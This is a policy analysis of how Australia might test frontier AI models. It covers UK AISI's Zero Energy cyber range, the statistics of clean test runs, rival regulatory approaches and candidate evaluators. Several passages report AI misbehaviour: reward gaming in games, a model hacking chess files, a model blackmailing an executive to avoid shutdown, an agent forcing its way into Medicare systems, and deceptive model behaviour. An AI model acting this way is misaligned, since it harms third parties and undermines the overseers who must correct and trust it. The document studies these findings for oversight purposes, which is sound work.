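UK AISI's report of 1 December 2026 on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, shows how these steps work together. The institute wanted to know whether a model could find its own way through a company network that competent people had tried to secure. Its previous landmark range, The Last Ones, simulated a small, weakly defended network. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete that range. Designers had planted a weak path for models to find in earlier ranges, but they planted none in Zero Energy. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a business network whose builders had worked out the likely threats and had the security design reviewed.

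Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI supplied a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, and the institute tested it from 10 to 13 November.

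| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | failed every attempt | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models worked without human help and built or repaired some of their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold much longer. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

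Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The safeguards were off, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had no active defenders who could notice an intruder during those 15 hours and shut it out. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the error did not make the range easy, but the best way to find out how much it helped would be to correct it and run the test again. The figure for GPT-6 Astra also excludes runs that did not finish, which is fair if they stopped for technical reasons but less so if the model ran out of time.

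Despite these reservations, the test is good evidence of capability, because the two newer models repeatedly did something the older one could not, on a network without a prepared solution. The institute had told the models to attack, so the test does not show how they would behave without that instruction.

Twelve runs at the median price cost about $2,000, far less than five months of specialist work on the range. A new Australian evaluator would therefore spend most of its money before it received a model to test. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about a week after the tests ended, and the public could not read the institute's results until roughly two weeks after the launch.

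### What a clean result can establish

Zero Energy produced a string of successes. A regulator will often instead receive a report that the testers tried something many times and nothing went wrong. The more trials they ran, the more reassuring that report is.

If a model misbehaves with probability p each time it does a certain kind of job, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest p still reasonably compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, this upper bound is close to 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%, because a model that misbehaved once in every hundred jobs would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all 300 without a fault.

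The test has ruled out only failure rates above 1%. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. To rule out rates above one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without a failure. With short questions, three million runs would be expensive but conceivable. At the price of a median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, they would cost about $500 million.

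The same reasoning applies to successes. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs of Zero Energy show, at the same level of confidence, that its success rate under those conditions is at least about 78%, though not that it always succeeds. A dozen runs can therefore be enough to establish that a model is able to do something harmful, but testers may need millions to show that it will almost never do so.

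The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Three hundred routine research tasks on a closed network can't put a limit on how often an agent misbehaves on the open internet after a website blocks it. Evaluators can learn more from a limited number of runs by focusing on situations like this, where they expect trouble, but the rate they find will apply only to those situations. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing what it called billions of runs. If an agent did something similar once in a hundred million runs, there would be dozens of cases in several billion, but an evaluator who sampled 300 runs at random would almost certainly see none.

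## Four views of how Australia should arrange the evaluations

Australians who have commented on the government's AI plans disagree about who should test frontier models, and some doubt that testing should be the law's main tool. Much of the argument took place in speeches, interviews and short statements, some of them months before the November announcement. Several people support parts of more than one approach. There are four main positions:

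- a public body should test models before release, with legal power to obtain them;
- evaluators outside government should do the testing, on terms that a regulator sets;
- Australia should rely first on cooperation with companies and partner countries;
- the law should concentrate on punishing harm or limiting development, and testing should matter less.

### A public body that tests before release

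Charlton argued in *AI Safety Forum*, a mid-2026 speech in Sydney, that Australia needs its own testing capability because AI systems already do things their makers never intended. In 2016, an OpenAI system playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon instead of finishing the race because that scored more points. In 2025, a leading model that was losing at chess hacked the files that stored the positions of the pieces. Another model, managing a fictional company's email, found emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials. Researchers found these behaviours in tests, and Charlton wants governments to deal with them while they are still confined to the laboratory.

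His examples support testing in general more strongly than they support public testing. One of the major AI companies ran and published the blackmail experiment itself. But a company can also decide not to run such an experiment or not to publish the results, and a public tester would not need to wait for the company to take an interest.

Charlton compared AI with aviation: "We do not let aircraft fly without airworthiness certification." He concluded that unaligned systems should stay out of critical infrastructure, which is a narrower rule than testing every frontier model before release. His institute, the Australian AISI, also has less power than an aviation authority, which can ground aircraft. The AISI works with regulators "without being a regulator itself" and needs a developer's agreement to test an unreleased model.

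That separation has some merit, because engineers may speak more freely to a tester who can't fine their employer. The November plan seems to preserve it. The new regulator would work alongside the institute on technical oversight, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*.

Henry Fraser, of the law school at Queensland University of Technology, wants to strengthen the institute itself. In July he argued that the government's funding of $29.9 million over four years was too little for the range of work expected of it. He asked for much more money, a clearer remit, greater independence, and stronger powers to hold AI providers to account. His main complaint is that the government keeps changing its mind. It dropped the mandatory guardrails, and it spent 15 months and $200,000 convening a body of AI experts, then scrapped it in February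 2026 with little explanation. This record is a good argument for putting a tester's powers in legislation, since a minister can close an advisory group more easily than a body established by Parliament.

In July, Greens senator David Shoebridge made a related criticism of the Office of AI. According to SBS, he said the office would have no statutory powers and amounted to "a single door" in the Prime Minister's office.

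Other supporters have argued for public testing since before the institute existed. Good Ancestors is a charity that works on long-term risks and helps organise the campaign Australians for AI Safety (Good Ancestors, *Horizon 2*, 2025). It told the 2024 Senate inquiry that Australia should set up an institute to evaluate advanced AI, lead research on its safety and work with similar bodies abroad (Good Ancestors, *Commonwealth Senate inquiry on adopting AI*). In another submission that year, it asked for legal mechanisms, which Australia still lacks, "to prevent dangerous tools from becoming widely available" (Good Ancestors, *Cyber Security Legislative Package*).

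In an earlier submission to the industry department, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, gave a reason for acting before models are released. It argued that Australia needs rules for the development of frontier models because some risks arise from that development and do not belong to any one sector. A health regulator can examine a model used in hospitals, but it has no obvious reason to examine one that could help somebody attack a power station, and the energy regulator might not hear of that model until after the attack.

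Open Forum's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?* adds that the United States is deregulating its technology companies and racing China, which makes the companies less likely to deal with the risks at the source. The article dates from Ed Husic's time as industry minister, which ended in May 2025, so it doesn't cover the testing that American and British institutes have done since. But the worry about depending on another country's politics is still reasonable.

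Early access could be useful even if nobody had the power to stop a release. Justin Allen of the security company Huntress supported the parliamentary committee's proposal to give the Australian Signals Directorate early access to frontier models, because defenders could find new threats before attackers did. But he warned in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* that the head start would help only if it reached the businesses under attack. Attackers often get into larger targets through small suppliers, so the agency would have to quickly share some of what it learned well beyond government.

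These supporters' proposals differ. Charlton describes a tester without compulsory powers. Fraser wants stronger powers but does not say they should cover unreleased models. Good Ancestors' mechanisms could take several forms. A public body that can demand a model before release would combine their proposals and go further than Charlton's.

### Evaluators outside government

Much of Australia's testing skill is outside the public service. In Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the government describes a joint exercise that checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Australia's contribution drew on researchers from:

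- Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO;
- the Gradient Institute;
- two companies, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs;
- the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales (UNSW).

The department published its account nine months before the government announced the Australian AISI. The exercise shows that Australian testers outside the department can contribute to international work. It is weaker evidence that they could build something like Zero Energy, which a well-funded British institute and a specialist security firm took five months to build.

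Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney and has worked with Google's Ethical AI team, thinks Australia should build on its expertise in evaluating AI. Her comments appear in the Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION*, which collects responses to the July announcement of the Office of AI. Johnson said that Australia might never build the world's biggest model but could lead in working out how to evaluate powerful systems and make them answerable to the public. She argued that a new wave of PhD graduates already has the knowledge and that the government should involve them from the beginning. She also wanted enforceable requirements and consequences when systems fail.

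Deanna D'Alessandro, who directs the university's Net Zero Institute, stressed that universities could supply independent research and impact assessment. Universities have other sources of income and a tradition of publishing results that their funders dislike. But they may take months to approve a contract, which is a problem if a developer offers access for only a week.

Soroush Pour, the chief executive of Harmony Intelligence, made a commercial argument to the 2024 Senate inquiry. In remarks carried by Medianet, he said an Australian AI safety institute would help create "a powerful new export industry". Pour's company stands to gain from such an industry, but the reasoning is plausible. An institute could be the first large customer for local testing firms. Those firms could then sell to companies and governments abroad, and afford specialists they could not pay for with Australian work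 alone.

The best reason to use evaluators outside government is that the government has an interest in the results. Ministers want frontier companies to invest in Australia, and a public tester that reports to those ministers may find it awkward to publish a damaging result shortly before a company decides where to build a data centre. Senator Pocock complained that the Prime Minister's office had vetted the parliamentary committee's letter, which shows that even an inquiry that insists on its independence can be suspected of political influence. Several outside evaluators would be harder to pressure than one public office, and they might find different faults.

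A private evaluator can have the same problem, because a firm that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The regulator could reduce this risk by approving evaluators, assigning them to companies, setting the minimum access they receive and requiring a copy of every report. The parliamentary committee's proposal to place independent experts inside AI companies would need similar rules, since an expert who works in a company's office every day may come to think like its staff.

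Johnson wanted experts included in the government's planning, and D'Alessandro was speaking about evidence for policy in general. Neither proposed a scheme of this kind. The audit proposal by Brundage and colleagues, which comes from abroad, is much more detailed than what either of them said.

### Cooperation first

Supporters of cooperation argue that Australia is in a weak position because it does not develop the leading models and its market is small. Daswin De Silva of La Trobe University told the Science Media Centre that the best AI laboratories are big American businesses with their government's full support, and "will dictate many of the terms locally". He noted that Anthropic had linked investment in Australian data centres to an exemption from copyright law. Albanese ruled out such an exemption in the July speech, so the government will sometimes refuse what a company wants. But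 copyright holders had lobbied hard on that question, and model testing has no comparable group of voters behind it.

Olivia Shen, an expert on national security and AI, said in The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026), an Australian Associated Press report on the November announcement, that AI companies could desert a smaller market like Australia more easily if they decided it was not worth the risk. A company could do this without closing its Sydney office, by leaving Australia off the list of countries that get a new model first. Australian hospitals, researchers and security teams would then go without the model while their competitors and attackers had it.

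The Rapid Review contains the fullest official case for working with the companies. In it, PM&C argues that close cooperation with industry is already the foundation of Australia's approach to cyber security and should be central to managing AI too. Developers know their models best, and information about an attack or strange model behaviour is most useful in the first few hours, when a call to someone who trusts the caller may work better than a legal notice.

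The Medicare breach gives this argument some support. The government learned of the breach only because OpenAI reported it, but the report came almost twelve weeks after the event. PM&C would add reporting requirements to the cooperation, and says that collaboration and accountability have to work together.

Some of this cooperation already exists. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports that it works with frontier companies on safety and security under memorandums of understanding, written statements of intent that usually have no legal force. Australia has also joined international exercises on testing AI agents. In May 2026 it signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes that give the Australian AISI access to shared testing methods, expertise and intelligence about risks, according to Charlton. He called the British institute the recognised leader in understanding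 frontier risks and said Australia's institute would now draw directly on its experience.

For a new institute, this is a strong practical argument. Australia would need years and a great deal of money to repeat what Britain has built, and a company that has just worked with British testers will be reluctant to answer the same questions from Australian ones. If partner countries share the work, each can examine something the others have not. Duties that match foreign law would save more effort, because a company could prepare one set of documents for several governments.

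Shen, in her remarks to the news agency, and Charlton, in his speech, made narrower points that someone could use to argue for matching duties. PM&C's call for international cooperation on standards could mean anything from exchanging drafts to adopting common rules.

In July, Opposition Leader Angus Taylor said the Office of AI would create "more bureaucracy" and hinder Australia's adoption of AI, SBS reported. A party that dislikes a coordinating office is unlikely to welcome a large new testing authority, though Taylor was not talking about model testing.

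A company can withdraw voluntary access when testing matters most. If its model is worrying and a rival is about to launch, it has a strong incentive to keep testers out by saying its engineers are busy. A developer loses little by inviting testers in when its model is safe and it has time to spare, so an agreement that works well for three years may be poor evidence of how the company would behave under pressure.

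### Liability, criminal penalties and limits on development

Within days of the Medicare breach becoming public, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of UNSW's AI Institute, told Information Age that Australia "ought to be prosecuting" OpenAI and that the company's officers needed to be held accountable (*Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, 2026). He later said he favoured criminal liability because he doubted any fine could hurt companies this rich.

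Walsh's case depends on his view that prevention was easy. He said a company that does not want its agent to break into other people's websites can disconnect the computer from the internet, and that if it does let agents online, it should watch what they do. If he is right, no regulator needed a sophisticated evaluation of the model in June, because the precaution was obvious and OpenAI had not taken it. The threat of prison for an executive might have led the company to do so.

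He probably makes disconnection sound too simple. OpenAI's agent was researching medical spending, and a company that trains agents to do web research will want them to practise on the web. But OpenAI could presumably have supervised the agent with the monitoring that it added after the breach.

The economist Quiggin (2026), in *We don't need to panic about AI*, also puts the responsibility on the company. He notes that nobody blamed the computers when network failures at Telstra and Optus left many Australians unable to reach the emergency number. In the 1960s businesses routinely blamed computers, until people realised that the fault was in the programs and the information fed in. Dana McKay of RMIT University made a similar objection to the word "misaligned", calling it "a bit disingenuous" because developers build models to overcome obstacles.

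Existing criminal law makes prosecution difficult. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer who spoke to Information Age, identified unauthorised access to restricted data as a relevant federal offence. But an AI agent is not a legal person and can't intend or know anything, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the company or people who deployed it had the required intention or knowledge. Hattie thinks that will be very difficult when an agent does something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. Avinash Singh, a criminal lawyer quoted in *Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026), says no current offence covers harm that an AI causes without human intent or negligence.

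The Rapid Review recommends a "failure to prevent" offence that would fill this gap. Prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone at the company wanted the harm or knew of it. The case would depend instead on the company's precautions. Dynamic Business reports that Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

The Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026) explains in *澳洲擬祭刑責防範 AI 危害 未設防線恐涉犯罪* that the idea has a precedent in Britain's Bribery Act of 2010, which makes a company answerable for bribes paid by people acting on its behalf. The Australian offence would go further, in 葉's account, because it would not depend on an existing crime such as bribery. Courts know how to recognise a bribe, but Australia's drafters would have to define "harmful conduct" for a model. An overly broad definition might cover every piece of bad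 advice from a chatbot, while a very narrow one might leave out the June breach, which exposed no personal data.

Michael Duffy of Monash University welcomed the government's direction but expects it will be hard to prove fault and to establish whether a harm was foreseeable. Evaluations would help with both. If evaluators had reported that an agent tends to force its way past blocked pages, a later break-in would be foreseeable, and ignoring the report would be evidence of fault. Liability therefore works better when someone has tested the model, though its supporters tend to present it as a stronger alternative to testing.

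Ed Santow, of the University of Technology Sydney, would make civil penalties the main tool, and told Dynamic Business he thinks they will be "much more useful". He compared the approach to workplace safety law, in which unreasonable conduct leads to a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can lead to criminal charges. This would be easier to use than Walsh's approach, because a regulator could act on ordinary carelessness and keep criminal trials for the worst cases. Its deterrent effect would depend on the size of the penalties.

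Shen suggested that the benchmark might be the digital duty of care, a bill on online platforms then before Parliament that would allow fines of up to $109.2 million. She thought a lower figure would look like a token penalty, and a much higher one might deter investment. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to 葉. For a company with a yearly turnover of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, almost three times the proposed Australian maximum. The Queenslander reports that technology giants have absorbed European data protection penalties of around $2 billion, which supports Walsh's doubts about fines. It also reports that Labor has baulked at linking social media fines to global revenue.

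Penalties deter companies only if they expect someone to find out, and nobody in Australia noticed the breach in June. If OpenAI had expected prosecution, its lawyers might have advised it to look less carefully through its old records, or to say as little as the law allowed. A duty to report would reduce that temptation but not remove it. Punishment also comes after the harm, which may be acceptable when a model reads some statistical files, but not if it helps someone make a weapon.

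A few politicians would put limits on the industry first. The Greens senator Mehreen Faruqi responded to the breach by calling for a moratorium on data centre development until appropriate AI regulation was in place. She said companies worth billions would not take statements or taskforces seriously, but would "respond to strength". Pocock later made a similar call for a pause on approvals. A moratorium would pressure companies that want to build in Australia, but it would not restrain a model running in another country.

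### Where the views combine and where they conflict

The government's plan already combines these approaches, as do most of the advocates. Charlton wants an Australian tester that learns from Britain's. Johnson wants outside expertise and enforceable rules, and researchers from Walsh's institute have taken part in joint testing.

These approaches could be combined. The Australian AISI could use a partner's results to answer some of its questions and run its own tests to answer the rest. Approved private evaluators could do the routine work. The regulator could keep a power to demand access from companies that stop cooperating, and the courts could deal with those that ignore warnings.

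Australia still has some choices to make. A company facing criminal charges will be more guarded with visiting testers, so the law would have to specify which findings a prosecutor may use. Australia may also lose early releases or investment if the duties are strict, as Shen fears, and someone has to decide how much of that loss is acceptable. Money spent on a national cyber range cannot be spent on studying the AI agents that Australian agencies use every day.

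That last point matters to Angela Colantuono, who runs SAP in Australia and New Zealand. She welcomed the November announcement but told Dynamic Business that the debate about frontier models had "consumed most of the oxygen", and that the rules would matter most for the AI already running in businesses and agencies. SAP sells such software, so it has an interest in the question. But the June breach came from an unreleased model that no Australian organisation had bought.

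The disagreements come down to four questions:

- Who is both competent to evaluate a frontier model and independent enough for the public to believe the result?
- Can Australia require access before release, or will companies delay their launches or stay away?
- Are the results of foreign institutes sufficient for Australian decisions, or does the country need tests of its own?
- How much does a test prove, and is that enough to justify restricting a model or punishing its developer?

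## Who could run the evaluations

The Australian government has not named anyone to evaluate frontier models. Apart from foreign institutes, the candidates are the Australian AISI, two agencies that already work with it, the proposed regulator, and private or non-profit testers. Any of them would need skill, independence, security clearance and money.

An evaluator should be independent of both the developer, which wants a good result, and ministers, who may want that developer to build a data centre. Many tests don't require security clearance, the government's vetting of people who handle classified material. But an evaluator needs cleared staff to use secret intelligence about foreign hackers or to check a model's answers against classified knowledge of weapons.

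### The Australian AISI

Australia's AI Safety Institute already has a stated goal to "analyse and test new AI models and applications". Its other goals include helping regulators respond to harms and shaping how other countries govern AI. Ministers announced the institute on 25 November 2025 as part of the industry department, where it remains.

Australia's AI Safety Institute has yet to show publicly that it can test a frontier model alone. It was supposed to have in-house testing of frontier AI running by 30 April 2026, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a ministerial briefing later released under freedom of information law. That day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice about Anthropic's Claude Mythos that used UK AISI's tests as its independent evidence. In those tests,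 the model's main advance was in linking single hacking tasks into a complete intrusion.

A five-month-old institute could hardly have matched that work. The Australian AISI now has its own technical specialists, and the department has advertised for a Head of AI Safety Research and Testing. The tests described on the institute's website are all joint exercises with other countries. They cover how AI works in different languages and whether agents leak data, commit fraud or create cyber threats. These exercises are useful training, but they don't show that the staff could design a test and run it on an unreleased model in the few days a developer might allow.

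The institute is headed by Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist who previously led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI. The establishment plan called for recruiting an officer at Band 1, the lowest of three grades in the senior executive service. If that is Conroy's post, as her title of general manager suggests, she ranks below the head of a division and would have little influence in an argument with senior colleagues about a report that might upset an investor.

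The institute's position in the department makes it more independent of developers than of the government. Its staff are public servants bound by conflict-of-interest rules, and they have no contract with a developer to lose. In *Keep Australians safe*, part of the National AI Plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources promises that the institute will give regulators "independent advice". But the staff answer to the minister for industry, and the founding release by Ayres and Charlton lists attracting investment among the opportunities of AI. No statute protects the institute's head from dismissal or guarantees a right to publish. In *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, Fraser (2026) calls for greater independence, and this lack of legal protection is a good reason to take up his call. He also wants the government to clarify how the institute relates to the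 Office of AI, which is drawing up the rules under which the institute might test models.

The institute is well placed on security clearance. It can have its staff vetted like other officials, and it works with the Australian Signals Directorate and the wider intelligence community.

Money is its weakest point. Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI on a budget*, reported these figures from a Senate hearing:

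| Institute | Funding | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Australian AISI | $29.9 million over four years | $7.5 million |
| Canadian institute | $50 million over five years | $10 million |
| UK AISI | $120 million a year | $120 million |

UK AISI has about sixteen times as much to spend each year as the Australian institute. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre for automated decision-making, puts Britain's total allocation at about A$460 million. The Australian institute's budget was $3.5 million in its first financial year and will average $8.8 million a year over the next three. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with equipment and overheads, $8.8 million would pay for 35 people, with nothing left for computing power. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

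Not all of the 35 would test frontier models, either. Conroy has outlined plans to work on immediate harms to Australians, especially the most marginalised, as well as frontier risks. The institute also has to monitor how AI affects families and businesses, brief regulators and take part in international research. If a third of the money went to frontier testing, it would support about a dozen people.

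Recommended budgets vary widely. In a January 2026 survey reported by the blog Failure First, 77% of 139 AI safety professionals recommended at least $25 million a year. Good Ancestors, which ran the survey, campaigns for such an institute, and some respondents might hope to work there. Still, the $25 million minimum is only about a fifth of what Britain spends. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* argues for up to $100 million a year, mainly on the grounds that Australia could lead a growing industry.

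A small institute can save money by borrowing tools and staff. UK AISI gives away some of its software, including optstop, a tool that ends a test once the results are precise enough. The UK Government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* could lead to staff exchanges. PM&C also recommended exchanges with frontier companies and cooperation with OpenAI's Australian Taskforce. A tester who has spent six months at a developer should not judge that developer's model immediately after returning, particularly if the company might later offer them a job at several times a public servant's pay. A cooling-off period would help, though an institute with a dozen testers would struggle to spare one from its biggest assignment.

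It will also need secure facilities. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that UK AISI detected its July incident, in which agents acted against real people and organisations, because someone noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. Staff then contained the problem within about an hour. The Australian institute's computers must meet the government's security rules, which are mainly meant to protect government information from outsiders. An institute that tests hacking agents must also prevent them from using its computers to harm outsiders, and needs people watching the network while a test runs.

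### The Signals Directorate and CSIRO

The Australian Signals Directorate and CSIRO are already the institute's technical partners, and either could take on more of the testing.

The directorate is the strongest candidate on security clearance and cyber skill. It knows how foreign governments attack Australian networks, so it could write more realistic tests than a civilian team. However, it is a poor choice as the only evaluator because it also conducts offensive cyber operations. If it found that a model was unusually good at breaking into a certain kind of system, it might prefer to keep that discovery for its own use. It would also have little reason to study risks unrelated to security, such as how a model treats lonely teenagers.

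CSIRO is legally more independent of ministers than the institute because it has its own act of Parliament and a board. Its AI researchers work mostly in Data61, whose research director, Liming Zhu, represented Australia on the expert panel for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2026). The report summarises research by others, so Zhu's role shows that Data61 has expertise in AI safety but not that it can run a large cyber test. CSIRO would be most useful for designing tests and checking methods, with the Signals Directorate helping with the cyber tasks.

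### Should the regulator test for itself?

The proposed regulator has no staff or money yet, so it can be assessed only on what Parliament could give it, which could include legal power over companies from its first day. If it also did the testing, it wouldn't have to wait for another agency with different priorities, and its officials would learn enough about testing to recognise a company's bad excuses.

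Australia already has a regulator that both tests products and enforces the rules. The Therapeutic Goods Administration runs laboratories that test medicines, and it can take a medicine off the market. The European Union has a similar arrangement for AI. Its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the European Commission, which the office is part of, can fine the provider.

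But if the regulator runs the tests, engineers may be less candid than they would be with a tester that can't impose penalties. Once the regulator has punished a company based on its own test, it also has a reason to defend that test, even if someone later finds a fault in it. And Australia has few people who can evaluate frontier models, so a regulator recruiting a team would probably take them from the institute.

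Australian aviation offers a precedent for separating investigation from regulation. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigates crashes, and the Civil Aviation Safety Authority licenses pilots and airlines. The law generally keeps the bureau's reports out of civil and criminal trials, which makes witnesses more willing to talk. Parliament could not copy that rule in full for AI, because a regulator that could not use an evaluation would have to repeat it. Parliament could instead let the regulator use the test results but bar it from using an engineer's explanations against that engineer.

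When a tester has no regulator behind it, its findings may not lead to action. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that UK AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when its assessment and the company's differ. The committee thinks a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable. This suggests that the tester should measure the danger and someone with a public mandate should decide what to do about it.

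Ministers have been less clear about the Australian institute. At its founding they promised it the capability "to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", which sounds like a regulator's job. Ayres later told senators that it would give advice and not regulate. Keeping the institute separate from the regulator seems the better choice for Australia, mostly because there are too few specialists for two full teams. The regulator would still need a handful of people who could understand a test and, if a company disputed it, repeat the important parts.

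### Private and non-profit evaluators

The best-known evaluators outside government are American or British. METR, a non-profit in California, tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, looks for signs that models deceive people or pursue hidden goals. Gray Swan, a company started by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, sells security for AI systems and runs contests in which members of the public try to break them. These contests attract more attackers than most public institutes could find. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that participants in one contest made 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents and succeeded more than 60,000 times.

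METR relies mainly on donations and has not charged developers for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits from them. Apollo Research began with philanthropic grants and also works for AI companies. Gray Swan is a business whose customers include developers, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A regulator should know this before assigning Gray Swan to test an OpenAI model, although it does not make Gray Swan's results wrong.

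METR is funded by donors, so it doesn't need a developer's fee, but it still needs the developer's permission to access an unreleased model. Governments need permission too. When Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from general release, UK AISI was the only non-American body it allowed to assess the model's safety, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. A company can choose among evaluators in the same way, which gives an evaluator that wants access to the next model a reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

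Contracts can also limit what evaluators publish. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text because METR had received sensitive information. METR added that this was not true of the other reports on its website. Readers can't know what OpenAI would have refused to approve. The same year, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because it deceived people so readily. The public learned of that advice because Anthropic, which had since trained a later version, included it in its own report on the model, though another developer might have left it out.

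Private evaluators also have trouble getting security clearances. A clearance normally requires Australian citizenship and sponsorship by a government agency, so most staff at METR or Apollo could not get one. They could still do most evaluation work, which is unclassified.

Harmony Intelligence, the Gradient Institute, Mileva Security Labs and Australian university researchers could get clearance more easily. They would need steady work before they could hire the staff and build the secure facilities needed to examine an unreleased frontier model at short notice. They would also face foreign competition, since the British committee believes Britain could become a global leader in exporting AI assurance.

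### The dismissals at OpenAI

An employment dispute in October 2026 raised a different question about independence, which is how freely a company's own staff can talk to an outside evaluator. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired three researchers for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

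The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way the company had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

An outsider can't tell who is right from these accounts alone, and would need to see the messages and the policies. A company may have legitimate reasons to discipline someone who carelessly shares confidential material, even with a trusted evaluator. The case also shows little about the quality of METR's work, because the dispute is over what OpenAI's employees did.

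It does show that an evaluator's independence is of limited use if the developer can dismiss the people who give it information. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, other employees can't see the evidence, so some may decide it is safer to send every question from an evaluator to the legal department. The answer could then arrive after the evaluator's access has ended. A law could reduce this problem by protecting employees who answer an authorised evaluator's questions truthfully through an agreed channel, while leaving companies free to act against leaks.

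The careers of two of the researchers also show how small the field is. In July 2025, when they led a paper on monitoring models' reasoning, Korbak worked at UK AISI and Balesni at Apollo Research. If Australia barred everyone who had ever worked for a developer from evaluating models, it would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. Barring people only from evaluating a recent employer's models would exclude much less of that expertise.

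### Accrediting the evaluators

Accreditation means an official body checks that an evaluator is competent and honest before anyone relies on its work. Australia does not yet have such a scheme for frontier AI.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit, is working out what auditors of frontier developers should do. Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, launched it in January 2026. AVERI does not plan to carry out audits itself, so it has no reason to write standards that favour its own business. Its money comes from donors, who include current and former employees of frontier companies.

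A regulator could base accreditation on the four levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose. It could accredit a firm for the lowest level without implying that the firm was ready for the higher ones. It would need to test the firm's skill as well as read its procedures, for example by giving several evaluators the same model with a hidden fault and seeing which of them found it.

Accreditation could cover an evaluator's computer security, conflicts of interest and record-keeping, which an official can check without settling how to measure every danger. Even a good scheme would not show that a model is safe. UK AISI has said that the science is too young for independent evaluations to certify this.

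The Australian Signals Directorate already runs a comparable scheme for computer security. It endorses assessors, who examine systems that government agencies want to use and report what they find. Each agency then decides whether to accept the risk. Parliament could set up AI evaluation in the same way, which would leave the decision about a model with someone answerable to the public.

### Three ways to divide the work

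The simplest arrangement would be for the Australian AISI to test the models and the regulator to enforce the duty. This keeps the testers together and gives them access to classified information. The legislation would have to let the institute demand access to the models, or let the regulator do so on its behalf. It should also give the institute's head a fixed term and a right to publish results after a security check. To avoid the British problem, the institute would have to report serious findings to the regulator, and the regulator would have to respond in writing.

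This arrangement would fail without a much larger budget. The government could fund it with a levy on frontier companies. If eight companies split $25 million a year equally, each would pay about $3.1 million, which is small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model. Parliament would have to pass the levy as a separate bill, because the Constitution requires laws that impose taxes to deal only with taxation.

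Parliament could instead leave most of the testing to accredited private evaluators. The regulator would choose the evaluator and the company would pay, preferably through the regulator rather than directly to the evaluator. Australia's financial crime regulator, AUSTRAC, already uses part of this method. In August 2025 it ordered the local arm of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance to appoint an external auditor and to nominate candidates for AUSTRAC to choose from.

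For AI, the legislation would have to provide for accrediting evaluators, guarantee them minimum access, and entitle the regulator to every report despite any confidentiality agreement. It should also let the regulator remove evaluators that do poor work, and limit how many years in a row an evaluator can test the same company.

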